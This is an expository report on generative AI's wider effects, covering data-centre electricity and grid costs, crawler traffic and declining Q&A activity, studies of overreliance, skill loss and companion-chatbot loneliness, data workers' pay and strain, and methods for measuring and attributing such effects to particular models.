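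Efficiency and use are both rising quickly. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt by a factor of 33 in one year, and the IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet the IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, partly because people are moving to tasks that use more energy. It also expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. The effects on particular grids and neighbourhoods are a greater concern than these global shares.

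### How a data centre changes a household bill

Much of the cost of electricity is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its lines and substations, and its customers use a million megawatt-hours a year. The fixed cost is then $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 250,000 megawatt-hours without needing new equipment lowers this to $80. If the data centre needs another $50 million a year of lines, and the utility spreads that cost over all customers, the figure rises to $120. If the utility builds the lines and the data centre never opens, existing customers pay $150.

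Data centres could also lower electricity bills. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that US states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power, often had smaller price increases between 2020 and 2025 than the country as a whole. However, these are comparisons between states, and companies may have chosen places that already had cheap power and spare capacity.

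PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. All the winning plants in an area get the same price, so a small shortage can be expensive for everyone. For example, if existing customers need 100 units of capacity at $50 each, they pay $5,000. If a data centre then adds demand for five more units and the price rises to $80 because few plants are left, the data centre pays $400, but the existing customers now pay $8,000.

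The total wholesale cost of power in the PJM electricity market rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026). The capacity part tripled from $6.39 to $19.61. The figures come from Monitoring Analytics (2026), the market's official independent monitor, which says that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. Capacity accounted for only about a third of the overall rise, and energy prices accounted for most of the rest.

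The monitor estimated that existing and forecast data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market, equal to 9% of the wholesale price in the year to July (Utility Dive, 2026). A household using the American average of 29 kilowatt-hours a day would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. The estimate excludes any effect of data centres on energy prices or transmission. The monitor attributed $29.4 billion in capacity costs over the last four auctions to data centres, nearly half of the $63.6 billion total reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

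Households are paying partly for data centres that have not been built yet. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost in the December 2025 auction, and about $6.2 billion of that was for projects that might open by the 2027–28 delivery year, according to Utility Dive. Some observers therefore blame PJM's forecasts more than the data centres. Ostrovsky notes that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. This is a good argument about who should fix the problem, but the forecasts are high because companies have announced so many projects.

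High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that obstacles outside the market are slowing new supply. PJM expects its peak summer demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. If new plants can't open in time whatever the price, customers pay existing plants more and get little new capacity.

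Regulators are still arguing over the remedy. In August 2026, PJM asked the federal energy regulator to approve an extra auction to cover the shortfall. PJM said the plan would work only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

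Contracts can address the risk that a data centre never opens or uses less power than its operator promised. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, even if they used less. Data centres could also ease peaks in demand by using less power at those times. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that US data centres could free 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, if they made the cuts when demand was highest. Operators would have to pause some expensive computers to do this.

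### Gas turbines in Memphis

Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, where it opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days and ran it partly on gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease. Ostrovsky describes an analysis for *TIME* in which University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines. Residents and civil rights campaigners objected that xAI was running the turbines without air permits in a part of the city that already had heavy industry.

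xAI said it was complying with the law, and the county health department had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need a permit. The city commissioned air tests in June 2025 and said they found no dangerous levels of pollution. Campaigners replied that the tests covered only a short period and left out ozone, which forms when nitrogen dioxide reacts in sunlight. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions.

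Both sets of measurements could be right, because pollution can rise sharply and still be within the legal limit on the days it is tested. The timing supports the residents' case that the turbines made the air worse, but doesn't show how much they contributed compared with other local sources. Continuous readings from the turbines' exhausts and from monitors in the surrounding streets would show that. The dispute isn't typical of data centres, many of which are far from homes or take all their power from the grid.

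Other towns have acted before construction started. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. A temporary ban gives a town time to write rules on water and noise, but its electricity prices can still rise if the data centre is built elsewhere in the region.

### Crawlers and empty question boards

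AI developers also draw on websites that other people write and pay for. Their *crawlers*, programs that copy pages automatically, gather text and images for training or look up information to answer a user's question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Their traffic costs more because people tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores close to them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that its main data centres have to supply.

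People who get their answers from a chatbot or an AI summary above the search results may also stop visiting the sites the answers came from. With fewer readers, a site can have fewer people to correct articles, answer questions or donate. It would then have higher costs and fewer contributors, and future models would have less new human writing to learn from.

The best evidence of such a loss comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared its activity with that of Chinese and Russian sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and of mathematics sites, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. A general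 decline in online questions would also have affected the comparison sites, so this relative fall is stronger evidence of an effect from AI than a fall on Stack Overflow alone would be.

Other findings count against a general collapse of online knowledge communities. Stack Overflow was losing activity before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of its decline. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no similar fall in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that social ties keep people there. Programmers who enjoy the company have a reason to stay even when a chatbot can give them working code.

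*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) examined 12 language editions of Wikipedia and found no fall in views, visitors, edits or editors after ChatGPT's launch. Views grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available, which may indicate a small effect. In October 2025, however, Wikimedia reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024, and attributed the decline to AI answers and a shift towards social video. It found the decline only after improving its detection of bots that imitate people, some of which it had been counting as human readers. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to social video.

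### Figures that would settle the totals

The most useful electricity disclosure would be each company's total AI consumption, split between development and use, along with the number of requests of each type and their average energy. Outsiders cannot calculate the total from a median alone. Bahi found that only one of 132 estimates fully counted idle machines and that none of the per-task figures included hardware manufacturing, so companies would also need to say what they had counted. For agents, they could report energy per successful task, including the energy spent on rereading earlier work.

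Carbon and water figures should be reported for each site. The carbon figures should include both market-based and location-based emissions, and the water figures should separate water used on site from water used at power plants. A national average doesn't show whether a dry county's water supply is at risk. Developers have been publishing less about their environmental effects, so regulators may have to require these figures.

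To settle the argument over electricity bills, grid operators need to know which planned data centres have signed contracts and bought equipment, and which are the same project proposed in several places. They could then publish the cost of capacity with and without the uncertain projects. Website owners need AI companies to identify their crawlers honestly and report how many pages they fetch and how many readers they send to each site. If Wikipedia's readership fell most on the subjects that chatbots answered questions about most often, and chatbot users rarely clicked through to Wikipedia, social video would be a much less likely explanation for the loss.

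## Effects on users and on the workers who prepare the data

A chatbot could affect a nursing student in four ways, only the first of which requires it to make a mistake. The student might give a wrong dose because the chatbot stated it confidently (*overreliance*). After a year of letting the chatbot work out doses, the student might be unable to do so alone (*loss of skill*). A student who confides in it every evening might come to feel distressed without it (*emotional dependence*). If everyone in the class drafts care plans with the same chatbot, the plans may become more alike (*homogenisation*).

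### Following wrong advice

People can trust AI advice too much and too little at the same time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants got advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 30.5% of the advice overall, including 28% of the correct advice, but still followed 61% of the wrong advice. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted everything, but were right at most 64% of the time. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often people followed the model, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. A label urging caution might likewise make people reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

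AI advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants were rewarded for accuracy and could decline to answer. Once participants had AI advice, they almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Advice from current models is not usually wrong in ordinary use, so these experiments show how people react to wrong advice but not how often it misleads them in practice.

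### Learning with AI and working without it

Most experiments test whether people fail to acquire a skill, not whether they lose one they already have. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the largest, participants worked on fractions for about 15 minutes, and roughly half had a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. The sidebar group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the other group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. In a similar test of reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

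About three in five people with the sidebar said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the sidebar, so motivation may explain part of this difference. Participants earned the same whatever they scored, and the test came immediately, so some may have scored lower because they were annoyed at losing the tool rather than because they were less able to do fractions.

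Longer studies have also found harm. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students found that unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. The paper's own study used millions of records from a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students finished problems faster but did worse on later supervised tests of the same knowledge. This study didn't randomise access to AI, but it found a similar pattern in ordinary use.

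Two other trials found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations) a week later.

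The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including tutors that asked students questions and simulations of business meetings. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.06 to 0.59. The interval is wide because the researchers randomised whole classes and had only 44 class-terms of exam results from the experiment. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial is better evidence for the benefit of well-designed tools than for the benefit of using AI over using none.

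Other studies found little difference in learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied 153 students in a course on mathematical proof. Those with earlier access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework but no better on a midterm exam taken without AI, so homework scores alone would have suggested that they had learned more. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reviewed ten studies of programming and found an average effect on learning of 0.14 standard deviations, but the interval, −0.18 to 0.47, included zero. *StudentBench* (2026) found that gains on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, were equivalent to within 0.25 standard deviations for AI and human tutors.

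Time limits may explain some of the conflict. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and students with AI moved some of their effort from writing to reading and searching. Students on the learning platform could stop sooner. How people use AI probably matters too. Most AI users in the undergraduate trial worked with the AI, often asking for explanations, and they kept their gains. The 9% who had it do the work wrote better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later, though they were probably fewer than ten people.

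There is less evidence about experienced workers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which raised concern that their unaided work had worsened after they began using AI. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes could be responsible, and the AI was not a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues with a more hopeful result. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones.

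### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less than before. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They altered the internal workings of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make some versions warm and friendly and others cold and formal. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

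At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4. Averaged over the month, people who talked to warm versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed a statistical pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which does not amount to a diagnosis of addiction. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (estimate 0, interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations).

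Both groups in that comparison used AI, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than no chatbot. Studies with other comparisons give mixed results. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which, every day for two weeks, 296 new university students texted another student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to the companion chatbot Replika or to word games for three weeks and found no overall difference in social health. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*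 (2026), by contrast, found that such apps relieve loneliness.

People who use chatbots heavily are often lonelier, but it is hard to tell which comes first. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants decided how long to chat, so someone having a bad month might both chat more and feel lonelier.

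Two studies followed people for about a year. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Increased chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Those who stayed more engaged spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were small, and 63% of the original 1,182 participants did not complete the second survey, which could make the results misleading if dropping out was related to how well people were doing.

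Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the texting trial, suggests that companions might help isolated people, such as some elderly adults, more than students who are surrounded by potential friends. This is plausible but unproven. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials of loneliness with 190 participants. Its interval ran from a reduction in loneliness of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23, which is compatible with a very large benefit or serious harm. At most, the trials show that a warm chatbot can increase attachment without improving well-being over a few weeks.

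### Better stories that resemble each other

As with the students' essays in the second section, a loss of variety shows up only when researchers compare many people's work. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser compared short stories and found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also made the stories more similar to one another. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by having AI generate 300 plots in the voices of ten characters. Stories based on these plots were as varied as those people wrote without AI. The loss of variety may therefore come from giving everyone the same model with the same instructions, which a developer could change.

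Homogenisation also depends on what people ask AI to do. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, the AI group's essays were no more alike than other participants' essays, although graders rated them 0.34 standard deviations better. Only 29% of the AI group asked ChatGPT to draft text, while 56% asked it to explain something. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research on subtler changes, in which AI moved writers towards opinions its output favoured and away from the styles of their own cultures. Both changes could occur even if plots remained varied.

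### When a small effect meets a billion users

A change too small for anyone to notice can still harm many people. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, their scores for emotional health follow a bell curve, and the lowest 10% need help. If chatbots lowered every score by 0.05 standard deviations, no user could tell the change from ordinary ups and downs. But the share of users below the old threshold would rise from 10% to about 10.9%, an increase of 9 million people.

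The weakness of this argument is that nobody has shown that chatbots lower scores by 0.05. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and their best estimate was no change in scores, with an interval from a decrease of 0.05 to an increase of 0.05 for warm chatbots. With an increase of 0.05, about 8.5 million fewer people would need help. Multiplying by a billion enlarges the possible harm and the possible benefit equally, so it doesn't make one more likely than the other.

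Larger trials could narrow the interval, but a simple trial would need nearly 80,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Even a trial that large could be biased. If unhappy people were slightly more likely to drop out of one group, the trial could find a difference of 0.02 that didn't exist. The argument from scale is sound only when there is good evidence about the direction of the effect and the people studied resemble the billion people it is applied to. Until then, a small possible harm justifies a better study or an inexpensive precaution, but not a claim that millions of people have been harmed.

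### The people who rate the answers

Chatbots may be warm partly because people compare their answers and developers train them to produce more of the kind people prefer. Kirk and colleagues point out that these judgements usually concern single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. They scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones generally did more to befriend the user.

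Much of this rating is paid *data work*, the human labour of preparing and checking material for AI systems. It occurs at several stages:

- Before training, workers collect, sort and label text, images and recordings. They may label violent or sexual material so that a filter can learn to recognise it.
- During later training, they write model answers and choose the better of two outputs.
- Before release, they score the model's answers and try to provoke dangerous ones.
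- After release, they review material that users or filters have flagged.

Preparing the data can be disturbing even when the product sounds mundane. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, an AFP report published by Dawn in 2025, gives the example of a system that learns to write autopsy reports. People must first sort and annotate the material it learns from.

Developers often don't employ the workers who prepare their data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it uses several data work platforms, which are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". A platform may in turn hire through a local firm. The developer can then publish a detailed account of its model without knowing raters' hourly pay, and raters may not know whose model their ratings will train. If a rater becomes ill, each company can say another was responsible for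 support.

### Pay, distress and the contractors' account

Hourly rates can overstate what data workers earn. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks and sudden loss of access to work. If a platform pays $15 an hour for 25 hours of tasks, and the worker spends another 10 unpaid hours training and waiting, the worker earns about $10.70 an hour overall. The report also describes unclear standards and a lack of mental health protection, though it notes that workers value the flexibility.

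*In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) reports similar complaints from underpaid workers in Kenya, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes how some have organised through the Data Labelers Association. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers in countries including Venezuela, Syria and Germany have investigated their colleagues' working conditions. Such projects can reveal problems that employers don't report, but they can't show how common those problems are, because people with grievances may be more likely to take part.

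*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises public evidence of sustained psychological strain among people who moderate content or label it for safety. They have faced repeated violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and pressure to continue while distressed, often with little support. There is much less direct evidence about people who compare ordinary chatbot answers. Their contracts may also be insecure, but their work can't be assumed to carry the same psychological danger as labelling videos of abuse.

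*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public collection of human ratings, lists safeguards that two contractors say they have for workers. Scale AI says it sets pay according to the task, the skills required and the local cost of living, and has specialists who review pay disputes. Translated says it limits new registrations so that workers don't spend too much unpaid time looking for jobs, and takes measures against overwork and health risks. Both accounts describe policy and give no figures for what workers earned or how many disputes they won. Linking pay to living costs also means that two people can get different rates for the same work, which workers may consider unfair even if the contractor does not.

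Some developers have tried to improve annotators' working conditions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, found that several teams had changed how they paid annotators, offered mental health resources or improved communication between annotators and engineers. It describes these changes as experiments, so they are not evidence that such practices are common.

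### Is expert work replacing cheap labelling?

As models improve, developers need people who can spot errors in law, medicine or advanced mathematics. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-qualified workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some of them may be training systems that will compete for the jobs they wanted. But educated raters are not entirely new. *Decoding Alignment* reports that more than 70% of the US workers who rated answers for an Anthropic study in 2022 had an undergraduate or master's education. In March 2026, Koebler was still reporting on underpaid Kenyan labellers.

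Expert work can grow quickly without replacing low-paid labelling. Suppose a contractor spends $9 million on labelling at $3 an hour and $1 million on experts at $50 an hour. The next year it spends $12 million on each. Experts' share of spending rises from 10% to 50%, but the contractor also buys a third more hours of labelling, and experts still work less than 6% of the total hours. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a shift to expert work while using more low-paid labelling than before.

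Payroll records could show how long data workers work and what they earn if contractors reported hours and earnings by task and country, including time spent on training, waiting and rejected work. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a December 2025 survey that asked Kenyan workers about hours, salary and graphic content, but it recruited them through a workers' collective. Researchers with access to contractors' full staff lists could choose workers at random instead. To measure trauma, researchers would have to assess workers when they start the job and follow them after they leave, since those who suffered most may have quit before any survey reached them.

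Data on how AI affects users' learning are split between companies and schools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that developers have millions of records of AI use but no measure of what users learned, while experiments measure learning in far fewer people. It proposes linking usage records to independent tests. With users' consent, a university could do this for several years and compare courses that introduced AI at randomly chosen times. If students' unaided scores fell only while they were getting used to the tools, the harm would be temporary. If the scores kept falling, or if graduates struggled at work when AI was unavailable, the results of the short experiments would have been an early sign of lasting skill loss.

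In a year-long trial of AI companions, researchers could randomly offer people a chatbot, a human texting partner or neither, and record how much time they spend with friends. The trial would need to include isolated adults as well as students. If chatbots displace human contact, time with friends should fall in the chatbot group before loneliness rises. If loneliness instead leads people to use chatbots, the groups should be equally lonely at the end of the year, and the loneliest people in the chatbot group should use the chatbot most.

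## Can a social effect be measured and traced to a model?

A year-long trial might show that AI companions make people lonelier, and each company that sells one could still say that its own product was not to blame. Three questions are involved:

1. Did something change?
2. Did generative AI cause the change?
3. Did this particular model cause it?

Suppose the retailers in one country hire 1,000 fewer call-centre trainees than they did two years ago. Hiring records are enough to show the fall. To attribute it to generative AI, researchers also need a counterfactual, an estimate of how many trainees the retailers would have hired without the technology. To attribute it to one vendor's model, they need to estimate hiring without that model but with all its competitors still available.

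Researchers have measured less than the size of the literature suggests. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies on all kinds of AI, published between 2010 and 2024. Of the studies on well-being, 54% were conceptual and 28% were quantitative. Most of the environmental studies were quantitative, but only 11% considered systemic effects, such as people consuming more of something once AI makes it more efficient.

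### Surveys and usage logs

A repeated survey can show change over time if its questions stay the same. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and by then about 10% of firms said yes. In November it began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the increase came from the new wording rather than sudden adoption, because the new question picked up uses in marketing, finance and administration that the old one missed. Under the old wording, the survey gave consistent results. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026).

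Usage logs record what people did, so they avoid problems of wording and memory. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to many models. Logs can show which models people use and how they respond to prices, but not what they would have done without AI. For example, METR (2026) estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 4% of the code changes saved on GitHub. Programmers would have written some of that code themselves, but the log doesn't show how much.

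### Why incident databases miss slow effects

Incident databases collect public reports of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 generative AI incidents from two of these databases by who was harmed, the kind of harm and what went wrong. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, many of which involved deepfakes. Only three incidents were about the resources that AI consumes.

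Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it must be sudden, so their counts don't show that deepfakes do 66 times as much harm as the demand for power and water. If the retailer hires one fewer trainee every month for two years, 24 posts disappear without an event to report. Li and colleagues give global warming and the loss of critical thinking as examples of harms that people can measure only over months or years.

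Reporting bias distorts the counts further. Sensational subjects that the public understands, such as deepfakes, are probably overreported. Companies have little reason to publicise problems they find during development, and employees who use AI without permission tend to hide it. Li and colleagues also had to fill gaps in the reports. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, nobody knew whether the decision was wrong, so the researchers assumed it was.

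Incident reports are better at revealing kinds of harm that nobody had listed. Li and colleagues added one such harm to earlier lists after finding cases such as magazines that closed their online submission pages because they were receiving so many poor AI-written stories. A report of a single event may also name the system involved, which makes the harm easier to trace than a trend. Where reports identified the tool behind a sexual deepfake, for instance, Li and colleagues found that the tool was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion.

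### Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs

To estimate what would have happened without AI, economists often compare a group that AI could affect with a similar group that it could not. Suppose that employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 92 after generative AI arrives, while employment in similar unexposed jobs falls from 100 to 97. The fall in unexposed jobs is the estimate of what would have happened to the exposed jobs anyway:

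estimated effect = (92 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −8 − (−3) = −5

The estimated effect of AI is therefore a loss of 5, not 8. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI, employment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.

A rise in interest rates could make the assumption false. If higher rates caused the whole fall of 3 in the unexposed jobs, the true effect of AI depends on how much those rates also reduced the exposed jobs.

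| Effect of the rate rise on exposed jobs | Total change in exposed jobs | True effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| −3, the same as for unexposed jobs | −8 | −5 |
| −6, because these employers borrow more | −8 | −2 |
| −1, because these employers borrow less | −8 | −7 |

The calculation gives −5 in all three cases, but it is right only in the first.

Economists are having this argument about the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that young Americans' employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April of that year and then fell sharply. The two economists, who work for Google, argue that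 these occupations are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as finance and information. They also note that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if AI plays no part. If a firm employs equal numbers of people of every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, it loses a quarter of its workers aged 22 to 25, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds.

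*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used unemployment insurance records to test whether interest rates could explain the apparent effect of ChatGPT's release on occupations exposed to AI. The release appeared to have a large effect when the analysis ignored interest rates, but the separate effect was no longer statistically significant once the effect of interest rates was allowed to vary with exposure to AI.

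Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who wrote the payroll study, reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. If they are right, the last row of the table is closest to reality and the comparison understates AI's effect. But their data on interest rates cover broad groups of occupations and don't separate young workers from older ones.

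They also ran a stricter comparison that removes the effect of anything that hit a whole firm at a given time. In it, the relative fall among exposed young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024, and they accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier decline. The later start makes AI a more plausible cause of the remaining fall, because firms had by then had time to build chatbots into their work. The unemployment records don't rule this out, because they cover people who lost a job and claimed benefits, and so largely miss graduates whom nobody hired. Interest rates could explain much of the early decline, while AI could explain a growing part of the later decline.

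A comparison can also fail because the supposedly unexposed group still has access to AI. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, web searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose on the first working day, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). *Beyond Code* (2025), which used a ban on ChatGPT to study software development, warns that people who get round the ban make its effect look smaller than it is. If 40% of users get round a ban, a comparison with other countries will detect only about 60% of the effect of losing access. In some cases it might detect no effect. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited generally used it more in their writing than scientists elsewhere.

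### Experiments and interviews

A field experiment doesn't have to assume parallel trends, because researchers decide at random who can use AI, or for which tasks. However, it is hard to find people willing to work without it. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a second experiment with 57 programmers, who listed the tasks they planned to do before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. For the ten who had also taken part in the first experiment, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase.

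METR considers even this estimate unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. This kind of experiment will become harder to run as people depend more on AI.

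METR learned about the missing tasks by asking participants. Interviews are useful for learning how an effect comes about and for finding flaws in other methods. They are much less useful for measuring the size of an effect, because people have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Some of METR's programmers reported very large time savings, but METR's first study had shown that such estimates can be far off.

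### When users can switch to another model

Suppose researchers have solved these problems and shown that the retailer hired ten fewer trainees because of AI assistants. Three vendors sell assistants that could do the work equally well, and the retailer uses one of them. If that vendor withdraws its model, the retailer buys from another and still doesn't hire the ten trainees. The model's *marginal effect*, the difference that withdrawing it alone would make, is zero. The same is true of the other two models. But if all three were withdrawn, the retailer would need ten more trainees, so their *joint effect* is ten trainee posts. The three marginal effects add up to zero, so their sum does not give the joint effect.

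Customers can switch AI models quickly, though the replacement may be worse. On President Trump's orders, the US State Department, the Treasury and the health department told staff in March 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Defense One (2026) reported that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. A court paused the president's order later that month, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's models to its own services.

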